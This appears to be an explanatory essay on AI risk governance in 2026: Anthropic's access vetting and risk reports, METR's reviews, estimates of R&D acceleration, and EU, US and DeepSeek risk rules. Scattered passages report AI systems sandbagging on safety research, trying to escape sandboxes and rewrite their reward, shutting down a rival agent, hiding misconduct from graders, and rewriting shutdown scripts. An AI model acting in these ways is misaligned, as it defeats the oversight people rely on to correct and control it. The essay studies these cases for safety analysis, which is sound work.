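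Further work can lower the error rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer for cybersecurity. If all of the removed blocks were wrongful, a 55% cut would lower the illustrative ratio to about 470 to one. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the block count alone can't show whether they make fewer wrongful blocks or miss more attacks.

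### Access by degrees

Anthropic can reduce wrongful blocks by improving the filter or by finding out who is asking. For example, a company that tests banks' defences will often trigger a hacking filter. If Anthropic has checked who the company's staff are, it can relax the filter for them and keep it strict for users it hasn't checked.

Anthropic moved in this direction after the suspension. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, including with the patching that had delayed Glasswing. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, security professionals could apply for it through a Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic divided into three tiers of access in October. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) extended the arrangement to the November models.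 Unverified business customers can also use Mythos 5.2, inside a product that scans their code for flaws.

OpenAI uses a similar system. Axios reported that by June it was already vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them its less restricted models. It later restricted the Astra models' hacking functions in much the same way. Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's programme and then applied to Anthropic's, describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. The companies differed more in the spring, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners. Some sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That is some evidence against the direst predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what a public release of Mythos Preview would have done, because Mythos Preview was better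 at writing exploits.

Vetting has weaknesses. An attacker can steal an approved customer's password, and an honest researcher who works alone may find it harder than a large firm to prove who they are. Vetting also leaves two private companies to decide which defenders get the best tools.

Anthropic still has to judge when a model is too dangerous for these arrangements. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for hacking, which requires a model to run whole operations by itself, invent new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. Thezvi asks what result would have changed the company's mind, and he makes the same complaint about its biology threshold. Scores on one test of exploit writing are now close to the maximum, so the test will be of little use for judging the next model.

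In November, Anthropic mostly had to choose which customers would get which functions and how often the filters would interrupt them. Withholding Mythos 5.2 from everyone would also have hindered defenders. Mozilla had been hardening Firefox with Claude models all year, and each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, but Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 by Mozilla's measures. Those flaws would have been in Firefox even if Anthropic had not let Mozilla use the model to look for them.

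## Anthropic's claim that its models pose low risk, and METR's review

Anthropic limited access to the Mythos models because people might misuse them. It must also consider *misalignment*, the danger that a model will act against the wishes of the people operating it, as Astra did when it covertly underperformed on safety research. A model can do this even before release, when only the company's own staff use it.

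Anthropic has published a series of risk reports explaining why it thinks the danger is small. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company still rated the risk "very low" in February 2026, but raised the rating to "low" in August.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

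These reports are a form of safety case. Suppose a sign on a bridge limits lorries to 20 tonnes. The *claim* is that any lorry within the limit can cross safely. The *evidence* might be a test in which engineers put 40 tonnes on the bridge and measured how far it bent. The *argument*, which links the evidence to the claim, is that a bridge that can hold 40 tonnes has plenty of margin at 20. The *assumptions* are what the engineers take for granted, for instance that the steel hasn't rusted since the test. If it has rusted, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

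A safety case can also go wrong because the people writing it already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

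Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model for internal use. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims.

| Question | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| What could the model do? | It is unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing (claim 1). |
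| What does it tend to do? | The faults Anthropic knows about have low expected harm (2). A severe unknown fault is very unlikely if it would affect the model's behaviour in general (3), and has low expected harm if it appears only in certain situations (4). |
| What would stop it? | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific faults (5). They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from an unknown general fault (6). |
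| What might the analysis miss? | Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat (7), and the risk that somebody deliberately made the model misaligned is low (8). |

The safeguards include monitoring what models do inside the company, automatically blocking some actions, reviewing code changes, and restricting which computers a model can reach.

The conclusion depends most on claim 3. If a model had a severe, general fault that was unknown, Anthropic thinks it only somewhat likely that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that means 60%. If there is a 1% chance that the model has such a fault and acts on it, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4%. If there is a 5% chance, it is 2%. So Anthropic needs good reasons to believe that such a fault is very unlikely.

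Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have such a fault. Two of them, its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its study of how it trained these models, each suggest only that the fault is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic relies more on its experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests. The argument from experience resembles the one about the Nimrod, and Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. It also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good test results weaker evidence, as with Astra.

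Anthropic has since published evidence of how training can produce a dangerous model. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model had cheated or could cheat. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, in simulations the model then tried to escape its sandbox, attack outside systems and rewrite its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had released behaved comparably. That is reassuring about the released models, but more than 10% of the environments Anthropic was using had problems such as cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings. The company found this in a review that began in April 2026, after it had rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training because of signs of cheating.

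The claims together also give less assurance than they seem to, because one problem could make them all wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic has underestimated what the model can do, a 10% chance that its tests have missed a dangerous tendency, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these errors are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. But a model that could detect when it was being observed might hide its abilities, pass the tests and avoid the monitors. If there is a 2% chance that the model would do this, the chance of all three errors occurring together is at least 2%, or 20 times as high.

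### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating partly because of Mythos 5's behaviour in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Models also hid their bad behaviour from the graders and lowered other agents' ratings. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low", so the increase was also a precaution.

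Anthropic also discovered that, for 11 months, the biological filters it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in total, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. There is no evidence that a contractor misused the gap. But any argument that relied on the filters during those months included an assumption that was false for contractors, and Anthropic did not know this at the time.

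### What METR could check in October

METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the 2025 trial run. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR objected that Anthropic used uncalibrated staff surveys and neglected how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

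On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

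According to Zvi, the commentator who writes as thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A conclusion can still hold when one argument for it fails, if other arguments support it. Anthropic reasoned this way in November when it updated its case for Mythos 5.2. It accepted that the new model had stronger covert capabilities and that this weakened parts of claims 3 and 4, but said that it had more than enough support for its conclusions. Zvi mostly agreed, but worried about reports that describe only what has changed since the last one. A company can dismiss each small change and end up defending an argument that it would no longer accept if it started again.

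Reviewers who see only a written safety case can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't easily tell if a factual statement is wrong. If Anthropic had written that its biological filters covered everyone, a reader would have had no way to know about the contractors.

The review also came late, and by 20 October the evidence was about three months old. According to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 3 had finished training and Model 4 had finished or nearly finished. METR's agreement about the July models was therefore weaker evidence about the models Anthropic's staff were starting to use.

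### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

The faster models improve, the sooner a safety case goes out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed of improvement with much better access than Jurkovic and colleagues had. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

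METR used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

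METR's estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's figure in an earlier system card was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than this because it included newer, unreleased models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress at research, where it is often hard to tell whether an idea is any good. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work as much as 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. One person's faster coding doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount if the work then waits for computing power or a colleague's decision.

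Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

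METR was right about that, because Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but left out its doubt about whether it had crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The two views are consistent because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high.

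Whether Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold in the autumn depends partly on the baseline used to measure progress. The policy refers to a doubling over "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a page on the forum LessWrong. METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already used AI. If AI had made them 10% faster on average during that period, METR's figure of 1.9 would rise to about 2.1 when measured against research without AI.

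Counting only the acceleration that AI caused lowers the figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 90% faster, and 80% of that 90% is 72%, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. For AI alone to double the rate, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate.

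Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.2 is also a poor guide to how fast its staff could work with the best model available to them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it wrote that internal use of the model did not double the speed of its overall AI research. Mythos 5.2 was a version of Model 3, and the early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic also already had Model 4.

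Anthropic's own estimate of the acceleration in November was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a factor of two or more. Thezvi objects that, given these figures, the company could not confidently rule out a doubling. Anthropic had also stopped describing its recent progress as a single jump and thought a steeper trend fitted better, which makes the acceleration more likely to last.

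A day after the release, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold after all. Thezvi quotes its updated S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. The policy applies to acceleration that Anthropic will "observe or expect", and the company now expected it from future models, though it still did not claim to have observed a doubling with current ones. This is compatible with the system card, but someone who read only the card would have thought the threshold was further away than it was.

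### What "low" means without a number

Anthropic and METR could argue about 1.9 and two because both had given numbers. It is much harder to dispute whether the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low", because people understand such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (Kent, *Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

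The possible range is even wider for rare catastrophes. Suppose "low" means a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in each six-month period. If five companies each accept that risk for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If "low" means one in 100,000, the total is about 0.1%. Most people who would accept a 0.1% risk would presumably want a say in whether to accept a 9.5% risk.

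A probability would also let readers see how much Anthropic's view changed between February and August. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk rose by half or that it became ten times as high. If a company had to give a probability for each step of its argument, it would also have to show how it combined them, and reviewers could challenge particular numbers.

The best objection is that nobody has data from which to calculate the number. Waymo can count crashes, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe of this kind, and a figure such as 0.03% might be based on little more than a few employees' intuitions. Readers could easily mistake it for a measurement and forget the caveats. Nobody could check the figure afterwards either, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in 50. A company might also be tempted to choose a low number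 if it knew critics would seize on a high one.

These reasons justify giving a wide range, but not giving only a word, which comes from the same intuitions and hides how much they differ. METR's estimate of "1.3 to 3" was useful even though it was very uncertain. Anthropic could give a range for the probability of catastrophe, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 200", and add forecasts that people can check, such as how many serious incidents its monitoring will find in the next six months. If those forecasts were often wrong, readers would know to trust the catastrophe estimate less.

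### The promise to pause

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

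The new policy relies more on disclosure. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public plan of its safety work. Zvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the reports should describe a model's total risk, even when the model adds little risk because rivals have similar models. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

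Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. He has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so pressures others to do the same. He thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, he argues, the world might get equally dangerous models slightly later, from companies that took less care. Amodei also points to restraint that cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June, and he thinks it probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

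Critics reply that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, perhaps including whether to work for Anthropic. Zvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it whenever it likes. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, gave the change as one reason he doubts what Anthropic stands for, along with its huge purchases of computing power and its spending on faster AI research.

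The condition about competitors could also keep every company from pausing. Suppose three companies are within a month of one another and each would pause only if it had a clear lead. None of them has one, so none pauses, even if all three have built models that they cannot show to be safe. The condition therefore excuses a company from pausing when competition is strongest, which is also when it is most likely to cut corners. Anthropic says governments and companies need to agree on a binding, verifiable way to slow down together. Such an agreement would solve the problem, but until one exists, Anthropic judges for itself how far ahead it is and whether it is more careful than its rivals.

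But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could rewrite it once it became hard to keep, and did. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but not whether it would pause if that meant losing its place at the frontier, the situation the promise was meant to cover.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it rates its own risks. METR published its findings while the company was preparing what could be the largest public share sale in history, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR's study of acceleration began before that promise and is separate from it, but it shows what such evaluators might achieve.

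METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it accepts free use of the models. Its access to the private version of the August report let it compare that version with the public one, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Preparing for a reviewer can also reveal mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the fourth of its hacking incidents while collecting records for METR.

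But before METR published its study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too.

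The second reason is a good one, since a safety report that sped up everyone's research would defeat its purpose. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its conclusions depended on it. The public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of that evidence. Anthropic could let a second group see the same material in confidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not.

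Embedded evaluators can make it harder for a company to withhold what it knows from the public. They do much less to counter the pressure to proceed despite risks, because Anthropic still decides what to do with their findings. If Jurkovic and colleagues had concluded in October that the risk was high, the company could have vetoed their review and kept using the models.

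## Written rules on acceptable risk from the EU, New York and DeepSeek

Anthropic judges for itself whether a "low" risk is low enough. Lawmakers in the European Union, New York and California have tried to set written rules for such judgements. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek also published rules for deciding which of its models the public may download. Engineers and safety regulators have argued since the 1960s about how to write rules like these.

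### Four ways to call a risk acceptable

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant near a village. The council could set a *fixed limit*, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing any given villager. It could *compare* the plant with a risk the villagers already live with, such as traffic on the main road, as Britain compares self-driving cars with careful human drivers. It could tell the company to reduce the risk *as far as reasonably practicable*, which means adding every safety measure unless its cost is far out of proportion to the good it does. Or it could allow the plant if its *benefits outweigh its harms*.

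These methods can give different results for the same plant. A plant that meets the fixed limit still fails the "reasonably practicable" test if a £5,000 valve would halve the risk. A very profitable plant might pass the cost-benefit test while being far more dangerous than the road, even if all its profits go to shareholders who live elsewhere.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits to work out what risks people already accept. He estimated that people tolerate roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from dangers that others impose on them. By that standard, the limit on risk from AI-assisted attacks should be strict, since most of the victims would never have chosen to use the model.

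Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues criticised this kind of reasoning in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People may have put up with a danger because they didn't know about it or had no alternative, so what they tolerated in the past is a poor guide to what they should tolerate. Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options, not risks. A villager may accept the plant because it brings jobs, and rightly change her mind when someone proposes a safer site. A developer with a new AI model also has more than two options. For instance, it can offer the model only through its own website or wait three months.

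### Limits for aircraft and factories

Aircraft designers work to a well-known fixed limit. Under European guidance called AMC 25.1309, any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this number from experience. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each one an equal share:

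1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So this fixed limit began as a comparison with existing risks. Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, but they can calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, combines fixed limits with the "reasonably practicable" test. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

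Between those limits, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Suppose 50 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000, and new equipment that lasts 20 years would cut it to 1 in 20,000. Over its lifetime, the equipment would prevent an average of 0.15 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £300,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the employer to spend up to £300,000 on the equipment. If "gross disproportion" means three times the benefit, the employer must spend up to £900,000.

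### Why these numbers are hard to transfer to AI

Aircraft regulators had an accident rate to divide up, but AI catastrophes have no such rate.

Attackers also adapt. If a filter misses one phrasing in a million and somebody finds that phrasing and posts it online, the filter fails for everyone who copies it. The same person may also look for a way past the second and third safeguards, so a developer can't just multiply the safeguards' failure rates, as an aircraft engineer would for bolts that wear out.

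Experts also disagree about the probabilities. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of prediction, debated for months. The median AI specialist still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If a regulator set a limit of 1%, whether AI met it would depend on which group's estimate the regulator used.

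Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance of an attack that does a given amount of damage. It would then work out which capabilities would take a model past that limit, and base its decisions mainly on whether a model has them. The three researchers think risk limits are more principled but capabilities are easier to test.

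For example, suppose 20 people a year attempt a biological attack. Each has a 1% chance of producing the weapon and a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing everything else, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 2 in 100,000. If the company will add no more than 1 in 100,000 to that risk, a model may raise the chance of producing the weapon from 1% to at most 1.5%, which becomes the capability threshold.

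Such a small change is hard to measure. By the formula used earlier for the Boston laboratory trial, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 novices in each group. In practice the company would choose an exam score that it hopes corresponds to 1.5%. The calculation is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit. If a critic thinks that 200 people will try each year, everyone can see how the threshold should change. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to set the risk limit, since the public bears the risk.

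### The EU code and its safety margin

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale dangers to public safety. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and developers can rely on the code's safety and security chapter to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

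The chapter requires each developer to write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sets no limit itself. For four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), the criteria must be measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so the developer has to describe a worse result than the one it got. Zvi found no such description in Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5.2.

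The developer must also leave a *safety margin* for what its assessment may have missed. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes too dangerous at 60% on a virology exam, and customers have previously found prompts that raised scores by eight points after release. The company should then act at 52%. The margin must also allow for tests that understate a model's ability and safeguards that attackers bypass. A model that sandbags, as Zvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra did, would justify a larger margin, though nobody knows how much larger.

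If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act, for example by withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, or by adding safeguards and assessing it again. METR (2025) drew up a framework around the code and California's law that shows the usual order, in which staff compare the results with the tiers and then judge whether the safeguards are strong enough for the measured level of risk.

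This is closer to a real acceptance criterion than most company policies are, but the developer still chooses where to set the tiers. If a cautious company set its tier at 60% and a less cautious one at 80%, the same model could be unacceptable at the first company and acceptable at the second.

Enforcement has so far revealed little about how the EU would handle that difference. The Commission's power to fine these developers began only on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also require a developer to restrict or recall a model. Four months is a short time to settle how large a margin must be, especially if a company contests the answer in court. Outsiders will also find compliance hard to judge, because developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but publish summaries only "as necessary", according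 to the August version of the framework from METR (2025).

### How New York dropped its ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter rule, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. As it then stood, the bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon.

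The bill gave no number for "unreasonable". American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a method known as the Hand formula after the judge who set it out in 1947. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $30 million and halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so releasing the model immediately would be unreasonable. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the delay would prevent only $5 million of expected harm, and the developer could release the model immediately.

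Such a rule can cover dangers nobody listed beforehand. But a developer might not find out whether it had complied until a court ruled after a disaster, and in this example a tenfold disagreement about probability is enough to reverse the verdict.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not ban unreasonable risk. Developers must instead publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

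These changes were modeled on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind the California law. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design their safety practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The disclosures should also help lawmakers write better rules later. Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

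Large developers must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no level of risk at which a release becomes illegal. A company could truthfully state in public that its model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and release it the same day, if its own framework allowed that.

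In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework required protections against misaligned behaviour for models with High hacking ability, and that this model lacked them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Critics can hold a company to a precise promise more easily than to a vague one, so the law may encourage vaguer promises unless officials insist on detail. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

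Even so, staff who know they must disclose a risk honestly may reduce it first, and investors, customers and journalists can react to the disclosure. But disclosure does much less to protect people who would be harmed by a risk that the company has described accurately and decided to accept.

### Releasing what nobody can recall

None of these laws forbids developers from publishing a model's weights, although this is much harder to reverse than launching the model on a website. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its first downloadable language model since GPT-2 in 2019, to run more safety tests.

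Anyone with the weights of gpt-oss can train away its refusals, so testing the model as OpenAI had built it would have shown little about what attackers could do. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to remove the refusals before attackers did. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) calls this *malicious fine-tuning*. The researchers trained one copy of the larger gpt-oss model on tasks related to making biological threats, and let it browse the web. They trained another copy on hacking challenges, then compared both with models already in use.

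Both altered models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High level in biology and hacking. The biology version did slightly better than existing downloadable models in some tests, but the researchers thought it did not substantially advance what was possible. OpenAI published the weights in August.

This was a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses, because OpenAI probably had more skill and computing power than most attackers. But it showed only the worst that OpenAI could do in 2025. People may later find better training methods and tools, and the weights will still be available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have since appeared.

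Irreversibility matters even when two releases look equally risky at first. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for three years, whether people use it on a website or download it. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does 240 units of harm a year. After six months, everyone will know whether it is dangerous.

- If the company hosts the model, it can withdraw it at that point. A dangerous model will have done 120 units of harm and brought 5 of benefit. The expected value is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × (5 − 120), or about 23.
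- If the company publishes the weights, a dangerous model does harm for all three years. The expected value is 30 − 0.05 × 720, or −6.

The probability of danger is the same in both cases, but only the hosted release is worth making. Downloads would have to bring almost twice as much benefit to match it. They may for some users, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to another company's computers.

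The company could also host the model for six months and publish the weights if nothing goes wrong. This keeps most of the benefit, but it works less well than the arithmetic implies. The hosted model has filters and the company can close accounts, so six months without problems is weak evidence about what people will do with an altered copy on their own computers.

### DeepSeek's conditions for downloads

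DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became famous by publishing the weights of capable models for anyone to use. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it in December 2025. A lack of safety evidence was common in China. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

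On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company still intends to publish weights, but it now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for letting people download it. It assesses each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe three levels.

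| Level | How the model compares | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against "red lines", safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

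The levels apply to each danger separately, because a model with mediocre overall scores can still be exceptionally good at hacking. If DeepSeek can't show a margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, release another version instead or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It could still offer the model on its website.

DeepSeek will also test models without the filters on its servers, since those filters don't come with a download. An outside evaluation in November tested a DeepSeek model both ways. DeepSeek commissioned it from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, which designed and ran the tests. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down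 in 12% of cases with the provider's filters and 40% without them.

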